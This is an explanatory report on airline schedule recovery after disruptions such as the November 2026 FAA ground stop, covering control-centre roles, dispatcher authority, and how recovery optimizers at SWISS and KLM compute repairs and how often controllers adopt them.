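# Airline disruption recovery: what controllers know that optimizers miss, and what it means for overseeing AI planning agents

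## What happens when an airline's schedule breaks, and who repairs it?

Airline disruption recovery is the repair of a flight schedule on the day of operation, after weather, a mechanical fault, a missing crew or a failed computer system has made the published schedule impossible to fly. Staff in the airline's operations control centre watch the day's flights and decide which ones to delay, cancel or give to a different aircraft. Many large airlines also run a recovery optimizer, software that searches for the cheapest permitted repair and proposes it to the staff, who accept, change or reject it. Control centres therefore have years of practice at checking plans drawn up by a machine, a task that many more people now face as they use AI agents.

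### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

On Friday 13 November 2026, almost every airline flying in the United States had a schedule to repair. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines and runs air traffic control, dates the start of the trouble to about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time in its *Nationwide Ground Stop*. Instability spread across 17 of the 22 centres that guide aircraft between airports, according to *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026). The government then ordered a nationwide ground stop, which held flights still on the ground until the FAA released them. Departures resumed at 8:15 p.m.

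The fault was in the FAA's own telecommunications network, and no official account lists airline planning software among the causes. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators on 2 December that a router configuration error in El Dorado, Arkansas, and poor monitoring of the network had contributed, according to Airways' *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop*. The contractor, L3Harris, blames an incompatibility between two types of router.

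Nearly half of the cancellations came in the two days after the FAA lifted the stop. The flight-tracking service FlightAware counted 9,201 cancelled flights on Friday, 6,698 on Saturday and at least 1,956 by Sunday evening, Lin (2026) reports in *'Walkie-talkie and paper just doesn’t cut it anymore'*.

The FAA gives a different count, about 12,462 cancellations, and cautions that the ground stop did not directly cause all of them. Some flights would have been cancelled anyway, and by Sunday these made up a large share of the cancellations. ABC News' *What to know about flights after the US nationwide ground stop* (2026) gives a cancellation rate of 5.2% for US departures that day, compared with a usual 3.4%. The ground stop's effect is clearer on Saturday, when airlines cancelled about one in six of the 41,000 scheduled flights even though they were free to fly.

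Duffy gave part of the reason on Friday night. A flight could still leave only if the airline had pilots and cabin crew for it, he said, and some aircraft would not move until the morning (Airways, *U.S. Flight Disruption Continues After FAA Lifts Ground Stop*). Javier Vidal, who heads a company that makes software for airport ground operations, gave Lin another part: aircraft fly from city to city all day, so after a long stop many of them are in the wrong city. Vidal's remarks about radios and paper deserve some discount because he has a product to sell, but his point about aircraft in the wrong place does not depend on that product.

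### How one late aircraft breaks several plans

A leg is one flight from one airport to the next, and a rotation is the sequence of legs assigned to one aircraft. An old Southwest Airlines post about its control centre shows a typical rotation, from Amarillo to Denver, San Francisco and then San Diego. The crew has its own sequence and may leave that aircraft halfway through the day. Passengers have their own itineraries too, and many are only connecting in Denver. A leg leaves only once its aircraft, crew and passengers have all arrived.

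Suppose the Southwest rotation has one more leg, to Sacramento. The times below are invented and are all in Denver time. The plan allows 45 minutes at each stop to unload, clean, refuel and load the aircraft, but a quick ground crew can do it in 35. A mechanical fault holds the aircraft in Amarillo for two hours.

| Leg | Planned | After the fault | Late on arrival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amarillo to Denver | 11:00–12:15 | 13:00–14:15 | 2 h |
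| Denver to San Francisco | 13:00–15:40 | 14:50–17:30 | 1 h 50 min |
| San Francisco to San Diego | 16:25–18:00 | 18:05–19:40 | 1 h 40 min |
| San Diego to Sacramento | 18:45–20:20 | 20:15–21:50 | 1 h 30 min |

This looks tolerable on the aircraft's row of the plan, because the delay shrinks by ten minutes at every stop and the aircraft's time on the ground overnight would absorb the rest.

The trouble starts in Denver, where the cabin crew and some of the passengers were due to change planes. The crew was scheduled to work a 13:10 departure to Omaha but lands at 14:15. The Omaha flight, whose aircraft and pilots are ready, either waits for them or leaves with a replacement cabin crew. If it waits, a second rotation runs late even though nothing on that aircraft broke. One passenger had 75 minutes to make a 13:30 connection to Seattle, but she lands 45 minutes after that flight has left.

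The pilots stay with the aircraft, and aviation law limits the length of their working day, depending on when it starts and how many legs they fly. Suppose they reported at 9:00 and have a 12-hour limit, so they must finish by 21:00. The original plan released them at 20:20, but the last leg would now end at 21:50, so they may not begin it. At 20:15 the aircraft is in San Diego with its passengers at the gate, and nobody there can legally fly it.

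If the airline finds no other pilots, it cancels a leg that would have been an hour and a half late. The aircraft then stays in San Diego overnight, although it is scheduled to leave Sacramento at six the next morning, so Friday's two-hour fault may disrupt a Saturday flight. Southwest's staff used the word "terminator" for a flight that ends its aircraft's day at a given airport, and Dallas averaged 17 of them a night. Each one that fails to arrive leaves the airport one aircraft short for the next morning's departures.

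The ground stop did this to thousands of rotations at once. Waiting counts toward a crew's working day, so a stop of more than four hours used up the margin of many crews that never left the gate. Gates also ran short. ABC News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to dig out* (2026) describes a passenger who landed in Los Angeles from Newark and then spent more than five hours on board, waiting for a gate to open. Vidal told Lin that airlines typically assign ground workers to several aircraft by scheduled arrival time, so when one aircraft lands late and another early, the same worker has to be at both at the same time.

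### The people in the control centre

Southwest's post dates from when the airline flew about 3,200 flights a day to 67 airports. Other airlines divide the work differently, but most of the functions the post describes exist in some form at any large airline.

At Southwest, the main people who repair a broken schedule are called superintendents of dispatch. This report uses "controller" for anyone in the control centre who decides how to repair the schedule. Three of the superintendents handled disruptions, one each for the west, centre and east of the country. A fourth made sure that every flight the next day had an aircraft and that each aircraft would reach its due maintenance checks. A fifth, in a newly created post, kept airports, dispatchers and the other superintendents informed of the plan.

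Before deciding anything, a regional superintendent collected information from several other desks:

- Maintenance control decides whether an aircraft is fit to fly and when it must have a check. The superintendent could not bargain over this, and adjusted the schedule to the aircraft that remained.
- Crew schedulers assign and reassign pilots and cabin crew on the day. The superintendent worked with them to get crews to where their flights were.
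- The passenger desk (customer service coordinators, at Southwest) argues for the repair that hurts travellers least. Its part was advisory.
- Air traffic specialists follow ground stops and other limits that the FAA places on routes and airports.

The controller who chose the repair was the regional superintendent, after hearing from the other desks. The superintendent did not need their agreement to choose between two workable plans, such as a long delay for one flight or a short delay for four.

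Southwest acknowledges in its post that a single aircraft swap by a regional superintendent could wreck the next day's plan. The colleague responsible for that plan then had to rework the routes so that every aircraft still got its checks. Both were competent and worked for the same airline, but the superintendent was focused on the next few hours and the colleague on the next morning.

### Who may stop a flight

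The room also has dispatchers, who in the United States are licensed and, unlike the controllers, share legal responsibility for a flight with its captain. The FAA regulation *Responsibility for operational control* (2014), which covers domestic airline flights, leaves overall responsibility for operational control with the airline and makes the captain and the dispatcher jointly responsible for planning the flight before departure, delaying it and releasing it. After take-off, the dispatcher must monitor the flight and send the crew any information needed for its safety. If either the captain or the dispatcher believes that the flight cannot operate safely as planned, the dispatcher must cancel it or release it again on a new plan.

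The captain and the dispatcher must both sign the release. eCFR's *Responsibility for dispatch release*, the current text of a companion rule, allows them to sign only if they both believe the flight can be made safely. Either can therefore keep an aircraft on the ground by declining to sign, whatever a controller or software has planned.

Regulators have also worried about pressure that falls short of an order. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, recommended that the FAA tell airlines not to suggest continuing a flight to keep to the schedule. The FAA guidance document *AC 120 101 CHG 1* records that advice in a passage about the support that dispatchers and maintenance staff owe pilots dealing with a malfunction on board.

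This protection is strong, but it covers only whether a flight is safe and complies with the regulations. Neither rule requires anyone's signature when the airline cancels a safe flight because it wants the aircraft elsewhere. A dispatcher who thinks a recovery plan is safe but foolish has no special legal power to stop it. Most disputes over recovery plans are probably of this kind, since a plan has to satisfy the safety rules before anyone will consider it.

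In Europe, by contrast, an airline must exercise operational control but need not employ licensed dispatchers to do it, according to guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), *AMC and GM to Part-ORO* (2022). Any dispatchers it does employ should have training based on international standards. The trade publication AIN reports that EASA considers the captain solely responsible, ultimately, for the operational control of a flight. EASA has also complained that the term "flight dispatcher" confuses discussions about who is responsible for what, because in Europe it is also a ground-handling job title with a different meaning.

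The United Kingdom, whose rules descend from the European ones, has tightened dispatcher training without requiring a licence. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA)'s *AMC1 ORO.GEN.110(c) Operator responsibilities* leaves it to the airline's operations manual to describe who is responsible for starting, continuing, diverting or ending each flight. Since 30 October 2025, under CAA's *AMC1 ORO.GEN.110(c);(e) Operator responsibilities*, an airline that monitors its flights from the ground as part of operational control should assign that work to flight operations officers or dispatchers and train them under a set programme. A European or British dispatcher may do much the same work as an American one, but US law requires the dispatcher's second signature and gives the dispatcher the power to refuse it, while elsewhere this depends on the airline's manual.

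### The repairs available

Controllers at all airlines have roughly the same options. The late aircraft from Amarillo shows what each option does and what resources it uses up.

- Delay the next leg and wait. This is the simplest repair, and the table above shows the result: it looks cheap until it meets a crew's duty limit or a connecting passenger.
- Swap aircraft. Suppose that a second aircraft of the same type is standing in Denver, due to leave for Phoenix at 15:00. It can take the 13:00 flight to San Francisco, and the late arrival will be ready in time for Phoenix. Both flights leave on schedule, provided that the two sets of pilots also trade places. But each aircraft is now on the other's rotation, and one of them may have had a maintenance check waiting for it that night.
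- Cancel. Cancelling one leg in the middle of a rotation leaves the aircraft at the wrong end of it, so airlines prefer to cancel a group of legs that starts and finishes at the same airport. Timing matters as well. A close-in cancellation is one that comes shortly before departure, when crews and passengers are already committed and have few alternatives left.
- Call reserve crew. Airlines pay some pilots and cabin crew to be on call. If the nearest reserve pilots are in San Francisco, they can deadhead to San Diego, which means travelling as passengers on duty to reach the place where they are needed. They could even ride on the late aircraft itself, and take over from its pilots for the last leg. The price is a few seats, and reserves who cannot cover anything else that evening.
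- Fly the aircraft empty. Southwest's staff called this a "position ferry". A flight without passengers from San Diego to Sacramento during the night would save the six o'clock departure, though it too needs pilots with hours left.
- Rebook the passengers. A US airline that cancels a flight must offer free rebooking or a full refund. It can also invite people to move before it cancels anything. After the ground stop American Airlines let travellers on certain routes who were booked for 13 or 14 November change once without a fee, to a flight no later than 17 November, as King (2026), in *FAA ground stop*, reports. Delta's offer covered travel from 13 to 15 November.

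Southwest's list also includes a rarer move, the "flag stop", in which a flight makes an unscheduled landing to drop off or pick up passengers from a cancelled flight.

Most of these repairs require other changes. The swap in Denver needs an exchange of pilots, the empty flight needs a crew, and a cancellation leaves passengers who need seats on other flights, which may be full. When one aircraft is late, an experienced controller can track these dependencies in their head or on a screen. On the morning of 14 November, the dependencies extended across thousands of flights, and every repair used an aircraft, a crew or a seat that another repair might have needed.

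## How does recovery software work out a new schedule?

Older recovery optimizers handle these dependencies in stages that match the departments of the control centre. They repair the aircraft rotations, pass the result to a crew program and then rebook the passengers. Newer ones search for a single plan that suits aircraft, crews and passengers together, which is a much larger search that still has to finish within minutes.

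People have to specify beforehand what counts as a good plan. They give the software an objective function, usually a total cost that it is designed to minimize, and constraints, which are conditions every plan must satisfy, such as a crew's duty limit.

### Aircraft first, then crew, then passengers

The sequential method starts with aircraft because they have traditionally been an airline's scarcest resource. It also keeps each department's problem small enough to solve in time. In an invented case where the method goes wrong, aircraft A and B are of the same type and are both in Zurich at noon.

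- A should leave for Vienna at 12:00, start back at 14:05 and land in Zurich at 15:30. A fault keeps it on the ground until 14:00.
- B should be in the hangar for a maintenance check from 12:15 to 15:45, and leave for London at 16:30.
- The Vienna pilots must finish work by 17:00. The London pilots start later and could come in early. The airline has no pilots in reserve.
- Each Vienna leg has 120 passengers. Forty of those flying back to Zurich connect to the London flight, which carries 130 people in all.

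The aircraft department finds a repair that keeps all three legs and the maintenance check. A flies to Vienna and back two hours late, and B leaves for London on time. The crew schedulers then discover that no pilots can fly the Vienna round trip. The Vienna pilots would land at 17:30, half an hour past their limit, and the London pilots can't replace them because they have to leave for London at 16:30. If the aircraft plan can no longer change, the crew schedulers have to cancel the Vienna round trip, and the passenger desk has to rebook 240 people.

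Yet all three legs could have left on time if B had gone to Vienna at noon and A to London at 16:30, though B would have missed its maintenance check. The aircraft department had no reason to give up the check, because the crew limit was not part of the problem it was solving.

Data from KLM, the Dutch airline, suggest how much this can cost. In *Integrated Airline Fleet and Crew Recovery through Local Search* (2025), de Bruin, van den Akker and colleagues computed aircraft plans within 0.4% of the lowest possible cost. Judged on aircraft alone, they cut the cost of delays, cancellations and missed connections by 40% compared with a simple rule that passes each delay on to later flights. But after a similar rule repaired the remaining crew problems, the cost was 47% higher than if the simple rule had handled both aircraft and crews from the start, and an average of 108 flights ran late instead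 of 42.

That comparison puts the sequential method at a disadvantage, since crew schedulers have more options than a rule that can only delay or cancel. The integrated method also did better in a fairer test. Eikelenboom (2022), in *A Real-Time Decision-Support Tool for the Integrated Airline Recovery*, ran disruption scenarios from Delta Air Lines through a sequential model and an integrated one. The sequential model produced unusable plans in 4.4% of the cases and cancelled 68% more flights than the integrated one.

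The sequence is still common. Hizir, in *Large-Scale Airline Recovery using Mixed-Integer Optimization and Supervised Learning* (2024), describes it as what airlines do in practice, and *A Benders and column generation method to the integrated airline schedule* (2025) attributes it to the problem's complexity and the short time available. Rodrigues, Turoboś and colleagues, in *Disruption Management in Airline Operations* (2025), add that many control centres still rely heavily on manual adjustments and experience. They present their own recovery system, so they have some incentive to describe current practice as backward, but their account agrees with the others.

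### Continental's crew software, 2001

*Airline recovery problem under disruptions* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) dates the earliest study of aircraft recovery to 1984. That study minimized total delay when an aircraft was out of service. The best-known early success in practice was CrewSolver, a program that CALEB Technologies, a company in Austin, built for Continental Airlines. It found new assignments for crews whose flights had been moved or cancelled, and worked out how to return them to their original schedules.

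Yu and Song, two of its developers, describe a sequential process in their patent *Crew optimization engine for repair of pairings during irregular airline operations*. An aircraft program produces a set of solutions, and a crew program then determines whether crews can support them. The crew program returns several solutions for the user to choose from. The data include a list of protected flights that the software may not delay or cancel.

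Continental used CrewSolver after two snowstorms, the Houston flood of June 2001 and the attacks of 11 September. *A New Era for Crew Recovery at Continental Airlines* reports the airline's estimate that the system helped it save about US$40 million in 2001, counting only major disruptions. The operations research society INFORMS gave the project its Edelman Award in 2002 (INFORMS, *CONTINENTAL AIRLINES WINS BEST PRACTICES AWARD*, 2002).

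### How the SWISS system divides the problem

The scope of "integrated recovery" depends on who uses the term. The KLM model repairs aircraft and pilot schedules and counts missed connections, but does not rebook passengers. *Sparse-Dense Flight Copy-Based Interactive Mechanism for Airline Integrated Recovery* (2026) covers flights, aircraft and passengers but not crews, and allows swaps only between aircraft of the same type.

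Google and the Lufthansa Group began work on a fuller version in 2019. Their system for SWISS, the group's Swiss airline, has two optimizers. The IrrOptimizer takes minutes to repair the schedule after a disruption. The Schedule Optimizer, which can run overnight, reassigns aircraft and crews for the following days without cancelling or retiming any flights. Controllers use the system every day, though they still make most schedule changes themselves. *Decision Support for Schedule Recovery at Lufthansa Group Airlines* (Davies, Duque and colleagues, 2026) describes how both optimizers work.

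The IrrOptimizer starts from a list of candidates for each leg. A candidate is one permitted way to fly the leg. It consists of a departure and arrival time, an aircraft type and, where it matters, the previous leg that the same aircraft must have flown. It does not include a particular aircraft, so in the Zurich case "Vienna at 12:00" is a single candidate whether A or B flies it. A plan includes at most one candidate per leg, and a leg with none in the plan is cancelled.

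Three subproblems then use the same candidates:

- The aircraft subproblem assigns a particular aircraft to each leg. Its costs are operating costs, such as fuel, and penalties for missed maintenance.
- The passenger subproblem finds a route for each booking or cancels the trip. Its costs are delays, changes of cabin and cancellations.
- The crew subproblem fills every role on every leg with a qualified person who is within the working-time rules. Its usual cost is the number of changes to the original crew schedules.

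The three subproblems correspond to the three departments of SWISS's control centre. Once the candidates are fixed, each subproblem can be solved separately. This division also helped Google organize the work, because one engineer could learn one department's business from its own staff.

The Zurich case is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose missing B's maintenance check costs €12,000 and calling in the London pilots early costs €1,000. For each passenger, a delay of about two hours costs €50, a missed connection €300 and a cancelled trip €400. The table includes only extra costs, not the fuel saved by a cancellation.

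| Plan | Vienna and back | London | Aircraft | Crew | Passengers | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Punctual | On time | On time | €12,000 | €0 | €0 | €12,000 |
| Hold London | 2 h late | 1 h 45 min late | €0 | €1,000 | €16,500 | €17,500 |
| Let London go | 2 h late | On time | €0 | Impossible | €22,000 | None |
| Cancel Vienna | Cancelled | On time | €0 | €0 | €96,000 | €96,000 |
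| Cancel all | Cancelled | Cancelled | €0 | €0 | €132,000 | €132,000 |

The aircraft department chose "Let London go" earlier. No department working alone would find "Hold London". In that plan, the London pilots fly the late Vienna trip, land at 17:30 and take the London flight out at 18:15, so the 40 connecting passengers catch it too. The punctual plan is even cheaper, and every combination not in the table costs more than €12,000.

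The software's choice depends on prices that people set. If the airline sets the penalty for a missed check at €20,000, holding the London flight becomes the cheapest plan. The same happens if the airline lowers the price it puts on each delayed passenger from €50 to €30, which reduces the cost of holding the flight to €10,900.

### The packing model

The IrrOptimizer combines the subproblems in what Davies and colleagues call a packing problem. A subsolution is a complete answer to one subproblem. For the aircraft subproblem, one subsolution is "B flies to Vienna and back, A flies to London, B misses its check", which costs €12,000. The packing model chooses one subsolution for each subproblem so that they all fit together.

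Let $p$ stand for a subproblem, $j$ for one of its subsolutions, $i$ for a candidate and $k$ for a cabin class. The variable $y_{pj}$ is 1 if the plan uses subsolution $j$ and 0 if it does not, and $c_{pj}$ is the cost of that subsolution. The objective is to minimize the total:

$$\min \sum_{p}\sum_{j} c_{pj}\,y_{pj}$$

The first constraint requires exactly one subsolution for each subproblem, so that the plan has one aircraft assignment, one passenger plan and one crew plan:

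$$\sum_{j} y_{pj} = 1 \quad \text{for every } p$$

The next constraint makes the three agree. The number $u_{pji}$ is 1 if the subsolution includes candidate $i$, and $z_i$ is 1 if that candidate is in the final plan:

$$\sum_{j} u_{pji}\,y_{pj} = z_i \quad \text{for every } p \text{ and } i$$

If the passenger plan relies on a 12:00 departure to Vienna, the aircraft plan and the crew plan must both include that departure. This constraint rules out "Let London go" because it has an aircraft subsolution and a passenger subsolution, but no crew subsolution contains the same three candidates.

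The last main constraint concerns seats. Here $s_{pjik}$ is the number of seats that a subsolution uses in cabin $k$ of candidate $i$, and $a_{ik}$ is the number available:

$$\sum_{p}\sum_{j} s_{pjik}\,y_{pj} \le a_{ik} \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and } k$$

The sum runs over all subproblems because deadheading crew members also take seats. A crew repair can therefore leave a passenger behind.

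### Column generation and the reduced-cost test

For a real airline, this model would be too large to write out in full, because the number of possible subsolutions grows exponentially with the size of the schedule. The IrrOptimizer starts with a few subsolutions and adds others only if they look likely to improve the plan. Mathematicians call this column generation, because each new subsolution adds a column to the table of numbers that defines the problem.

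To decide what is worth adding, the software first solves an easier version of the packing model, which may mix fractions of different subsolutions. The solution comes with a price for every constraint, known as a dual variable. These prices give the reduced cost of a new subsolution:

$$r_{pj} = c_{pj} - \sigma_p - \sum_{i} u_{pji}\,\pi_{pi} - \sum_{i}\sum_{k} s_{pjik}\,\gamma_{ik}$$

The term $\sigma_p$ is roughly the share of the current plan's cost that falls on subproblem $p$. The price $\pi_{pi}$ is positive if the rest of the plan would gain from that subproblem's use of candidate $i$. The price $\gamma_{ik}$ is zero or negative, so using scarce seats makes a subsolution more expensive. If $r_{pj}$ is negative, the software adds the subsolution to the model.

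Suppose in the Zurich case the software has so far found only "Hold London" and "Cancel all". Its best plan costs €17,500 and seats are plentiful. One valid set of prices assigns the whole €17,500 to the passenger subproblem. Starting from these prices, the software takes three rounds to find the punctual plan.

1. Passengers would cost nothing if every leg left on time. That subsolution has a reduced cost of 0 − 17,500 = −17,500, so the software adds it. The matching aircraft subsolution has a reduced cost of +12,000, since no price yet rewards a punctual departure, and it stays out.
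2. The passenger subproblem now has a use for punctual departures. The new prices make them worth €17,500 to the aircraft subproblem, whose reduced cost becomes 12,000 − 17,500 = −5,500. The software adds the aircraft subsolution.
3. Only the crew subsolution is missing. The punctual departures are now worth €5,500 to the crew subproblem, which would incur no cost of its own. Its reduced cost is therefore −5,500, and the software adds it as well.

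All three subproblems now have a subsolution with the same candidates, and the packing model selects the punctual plan at €12,000. The prices supplied the information that the departments failed to exchange in the sequential version. The aircraft subproblem produced a subsolution with a missed check because the prices reflected what passengers would gain.

The price of punctual departures rose from zero to €17,500 between the first and second rounds. Prices in the real system also swing widely at first, so the IrrOptimizer penalizes large changes from earlier values.

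When no subproblem can produce a subsolution with a negative reduced cost, the easier version of the model cannot improve further. The software must then choose whole subsolutions, rather than fractions of them, from those it has collected. Proving that the resulting plan is the cheapest possible would require a further procedure, branch and price, which the developers have not implemented.

### Searching against the clock

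A plan is useless if it arrives after the flight should have left, so the IrrOptimizer looks for an acceptable plan first and improves it while time remains. It starts with deliberately pessimistic cost estimates, calculated as if no passenger could be rebooked and no other flight would wait. It also solves the subproblems one after another until their solutions agree. The integrated system therefore still uses the sequential method to get a first answer quickly.

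Most of the computing time goes into the subproblems, which take longer to solve when there are more candidates. The IrrOptimizer saves time with large neighbourhood search, which leaves out most candidates and keeps those close to the original schedule or to the best plan so far. After each round, it changes the selection, giving more candidates to legs that are still late or otherwise disrupted, or to every leg if the plan has stopped improving. It always keeps the candidates already in the best plan.

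The search can end early if it has admitted every candidate and found nothing better, but in practice it almost always runs until the time limit. If a controller spots a cheaper repair, the software may have run out of time before reaching it, so there isn't necessarily an error in the data or the costs.

### Crew rules and the option to cancel

Crew rules vary between the group's airlines, and even between groups of staff at one airline. They fill several books, and new regulations or labour agreements change some of them every year or two. Google's engineers programmed only the basic rules into the optimizer, such as the requirement that each flight have enough people in each role. The airline writes the rest as a separate program and sends it with each request. The optimizer treats this program as a black box. It submits a sequence of legs for a crew member, and the program returns whether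 the sequence is legal and what it costs.

To repair the crew schedules, the IrrOptimizer takes the earliest flight that breaks a rule, generates legal alternatives for the crews who could cover it, chooses the cheapest combination and moves on to the next problem. Once every flight is legal, it picks flights at random and tries to find cheaper crews for them.

The Schedule Optimizer uses a simpler check. It generates an aircraft plan and tests whether any legal set of crews could fly it. If none could, it rules out that plan and tries again. Each time, this removes only a small fraction of the possible plans, so the search could take far too long. The software therefore starts with an assignment of aircraft types known to work for the crews. It first tries plans that change few of those types, then gradually allows more changes. Controllers also find plans with few changes easier to carry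 out.

No checker can guarantee that a legal crew exists. The IrrOptimizer handles this by requiring that every flight still to depart can be cancelled. Cancelling them all is a terrible plan, but it breaks no rule, so the software always has some answer. Similarly, the last resort in the passenger subproblem is to cancel every booking.

The rule matters most when the data contain a mistake. Suppose a database places an aircraft in Geneva when it is actually in Zurich. If its next flight could not be cancelled, no plan would satisfy the constraints, and the controller would get an error message instead of a schedule for the other flights. With the rule, the software cancels the impossible flight and plans the rest. Davies and colleagues point out that this helps users find flights that have inconsistent data or need a manual repair. A proposed cancellation may therefore be the cheapest choice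 or the result of an error in the input, and the controller has to work out which.

Continental instead kept a list of protected flights that the software could not cancel. Under the SWISS rule, an airline can protect a flight only by assigning a very high cost to cancelling it, so the software can still cancel the flight if every alternative costs more.

### KLM's faster search

De Bruin and colleagues use a local search instead of a packing model. The search starts with the broken schedule and changes it in small steps. At each step it picks a problem at random, such as an aircraft due to leave before it has arrived, and tries a change that might fix it. It can swap a series of flights between two aircraft or two crews, move the flights to another aircraft, or delay or cancel them.

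The search always keeps a change that lowers the total cost. It sometimes keeps one that raises the cost from $c$ to $c'$, with probability

$$e^{(c-c')/T}$$

where $T$ is a number, called the temperature, that falls as the search goes on. If a change adds €1,000, the search accepts it 37% of the time when $T$ is 1,000, and less than 1% of the time when $T$ is 200. Accepting a worse plan early on can open the way to a better one that no series of improvements would reach. For the same reason the search may let flights overlap or a crew exceed its hours for a while, at a penalty that rises during the run.

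The test used KLM's European network of about 500 flights a day, with one hub and six aircraft types, and allowed changes over 72 hours. The researchers generated 200 cases, split evenly across two kinds of disruption and four times of day. In half of the cases, a quarter of the flights in the air were late, by an average of 30 minutes. In the other half, an aircraft, a crew or both became unavailable for six to twelve hours. Average run times were below 30 seconds.

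The headline result is a saving of about 40% in the cost of delays, cancellations and missed connections, compared with the simple rule from the sequential comparison. That rule takes problems in order of time, delays the flights that follow and cancels a series of flights if delay does not help. Because the comparison was with this rule rather than a KLM controller, the figure does not show how much the software would save an airline with experienced staff. Total cost, which also includes operating costs for the whole network, fell by only about 1%. The averages also cover only the cases that every method could solve. The simple rule failed in more than a third of the delay cases and more than half of the others, while the local search solved them all.

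The model is fast partly because it covers pilots but not cabin crew, cannot move crew as passengers, and treats maintenance as fixed. It could not find the punctual plan in the Zurich case, because that plan meant giving up a maintenance check.

### What learned methods add

Several researchers use machine learning to narrow what an optimizer has to search. Rashedi, Sankey and colleagues (2025), in *A machine learning approach for solution space reduction in aircraft disruption recovery*, trained a model on disruptions they had already solved. For a new disruption, the model discards options that are unlikely to belong to the best plan, and an ordinary optimizer searches the rest. On historical cases from a large US airline, with a two-minute limit, the result was within 1.5% of the lowest possible cost. The method covers aircraft only. Hizir applies a similar idea to schedules from US airlines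 with more than 2,500 flights a day, turning patterns in past solutions into additional constraints.

Eikelenboom's integrated model uses machine learning to select the aircraft and crews that are likely to matter. This selection made the model 15 times faster on average and raised the share of cases solved in under two minutes from 13% to 96%. The model found the cheapest plan in 58% of the cases, and its plans cancelled more flights than the cheapest plans did.

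In these methods the optimizer still applies the constraints, so if the learned part discards a useful option, the airline gets a plan that is more expensive but follows the model's rules. The risk is probably greatest when a disruption is unlike any in the training data.

Reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards, has had mixed results in schedule recovery. *Towards efficient airline disruption recovery with reinforcement learning* (2023) uses it to choose which kind of change a local search should try next, and comes within 1.5% of a standard optimizer on small problems. Oosthoek (2026), in *Airline Disruption Management*, used it to repair aircraft schedules directly. The results got worse as training went on, and the software did better while it was still trying actions at random than when it followed what it had learned. This one master's thesis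 does not rule out the approach, but the methods with good results all rely mainly on an optimizer or a search procedure.

### Where human judgment enters as a number

All of these methods minimize a cost within limits that people set. In the SWISS system, at least the following numbers depend on human judgment.

| Number | What somebody has to judge | What it changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of passenger dissatisfaction | How much future business the airline loses when it delays or strands someone | Which flights and connections the plan protects |
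| Penalty for missed maintenance | How hard it is to postpone a check | Whether an aircraft can skip the hangar to cover a flight |
| Minimum turnaround time | How fast staff can empty, clean, refuel and load a given aircraft | Which swaps the software may consider |
| Minimum connection time | How long a passenger needs, given the gates, passport checks and access to priority lanes | Who keeps a connection and who needs a new route |
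| Penalty for tight ground times | How much spare time tomorrow's schedule should have | How easily a small delay spreads |
| Cost of a crew change | How much disturbance to crews and controllers a saving is worth | Which of two otherwise equal plans wins |
| Time limit | How long controllers can wait | How many alternatives the software examines |

Passenger costs are the largest part of the total. Regulations prescribe some of them, such as compensation for long delays. The cost of dissatisfaction is an estimate of how much less often a passenger will book with the airline after a bad experience. The developers calibrated these costs by hand in consultation with controllers, so the objective function already includes some of the controllers' experience. The dissatisfaction estimate remains uncertain because an airline rarely learns why a particular customer did not come back.

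Minimum turnaround times also require a choice, though they look more like facts. The late aircraft from Amarillo had 45 minutes at each stop, but a quick ground crew needed only 35. An optimizer with a minimum of 45 will reject a swap that leaves 40 minutes, even if everyone at the gate knows it would work. If the minimum is 35, it will accept the swap even when the ground crew is short-handed.

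The penalty for tight ground times stops the Schedule Optimizer from packing the most fuel-efficient aircraft with flights and leaving no room for delay. It favours either a few spare minutes between flights or a gap long enough to take over another aircraft's flight. A gap of one or two hours is longer than needed to absorb a small delay but too short to cover another flight.

The KLM researchers tested how much such numbers matter by replacing their costs with a version that rewards punctuality, counts a delay of more than 15 minutes ten times as heavily and leaves out connections. In the cases with late flights, the average number of delayed flights fell from 44 to 27, while missed connections rose from 44 to 61. Under the original costs, the delays, cancellations and missed connections in the new plans cost passengers and the airline 15% more. The algorithm worked correctly both times,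 and the choice between the two sets of plans depends on what the airline wants.

A further test added a penalty for each change of aircraft or crew. The resulting plans stayed closer to the original schedule but cost more. De Bruin and colleagues suggest the extra cost may be worthwhile, since staff have to communicate every change to many other people.

### Most of the work was in the data

About 20 software developers spent four years on the SWISS system's data and user interfaces, while only five people worked on the optimizers. Crew schedules, maintenance plans and passenger bookings are in separate databases, some of which differ between Lufthansa airlines. The developers built a common data layer that converts updates from all these databases into one format.

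The databases can also contradict each other. One may show that an aircraft took off at a time when another still has it scheduled for a maintenance check. Either the mechanics finished early, or somebody cancelled the check and the aircraft needs a new appointment. The two explanations lead to different plans. Controllers run the software several times a day under time pressure, which leaves little time to phone the hangar and correct each entry, so the system has to resolve such conflicts automatically or give controllers a quick way to do it.

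The software can plan only with data that someone has entered. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that users may change a proposed plan because of factors that are not yet in the system.

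## Which decisions does the software make, and which do people keep?

SWISS controllers choose when to run the software, and they can publish its plan, edit it or throw it away. People formally make every decision, but a controller who publishes a plan with dozens of changes can hardly have weighed each one, so in effect the software makes many of the smaller choices. Few airlines report how often this happens, and the most detailed figures come from SWISS.

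### What the SWISS figures count

Davies and colleagues report that controllers used the Schedule Optimizer on 1,038 days between January 2022 and January 2025, more than nine days in ten. On those days, controllers published its results as the airline's official plan 6,797 times, or six to seven times a day on average. They accepted 222,714 changes the software proposed, which made up 26% of all the changes they made. They worked out the other 74%, roughly 634,000 changes, by hand.

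It is easy to misread the 26% as an acceptance rate. An acceptance rate is the share of the software's proposals that controllers take up, whereas the SWISS figure is the share of the controllers' changes that came from the software. If $A$ is the number of accepted changes, $M$ the number of manual ones and $P$ the number that the software proposed, then

$$\text{share of all changes} = \frac{A}{A+M}, \qquad \text{acceptance rate} = \frac{A}{P}$$

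Davies and colleagues report how many of the software's changes controllers accepted ($A$) and what share of all changes these made up. The number controllers made themselves ($M$) can be calculated from those figures, but the paper doesn't report how many changes the software proposed ($P$). Suppose that on one day controllers accept 100 changes from the software and make 285 of their own, so the software's share is 26%. They would have accepted nearly all of its proposals if it made 105 that day, but only one in ten if it made 1,000. The published share fits both cases, so we can't tell from it whether controllers trust the software.

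The share can also change for reasons unrelated to trust. On a stormy day, controllers make many small repairs by hand and $M$ goes up, so the share falls even if they accept every plan the software produces.

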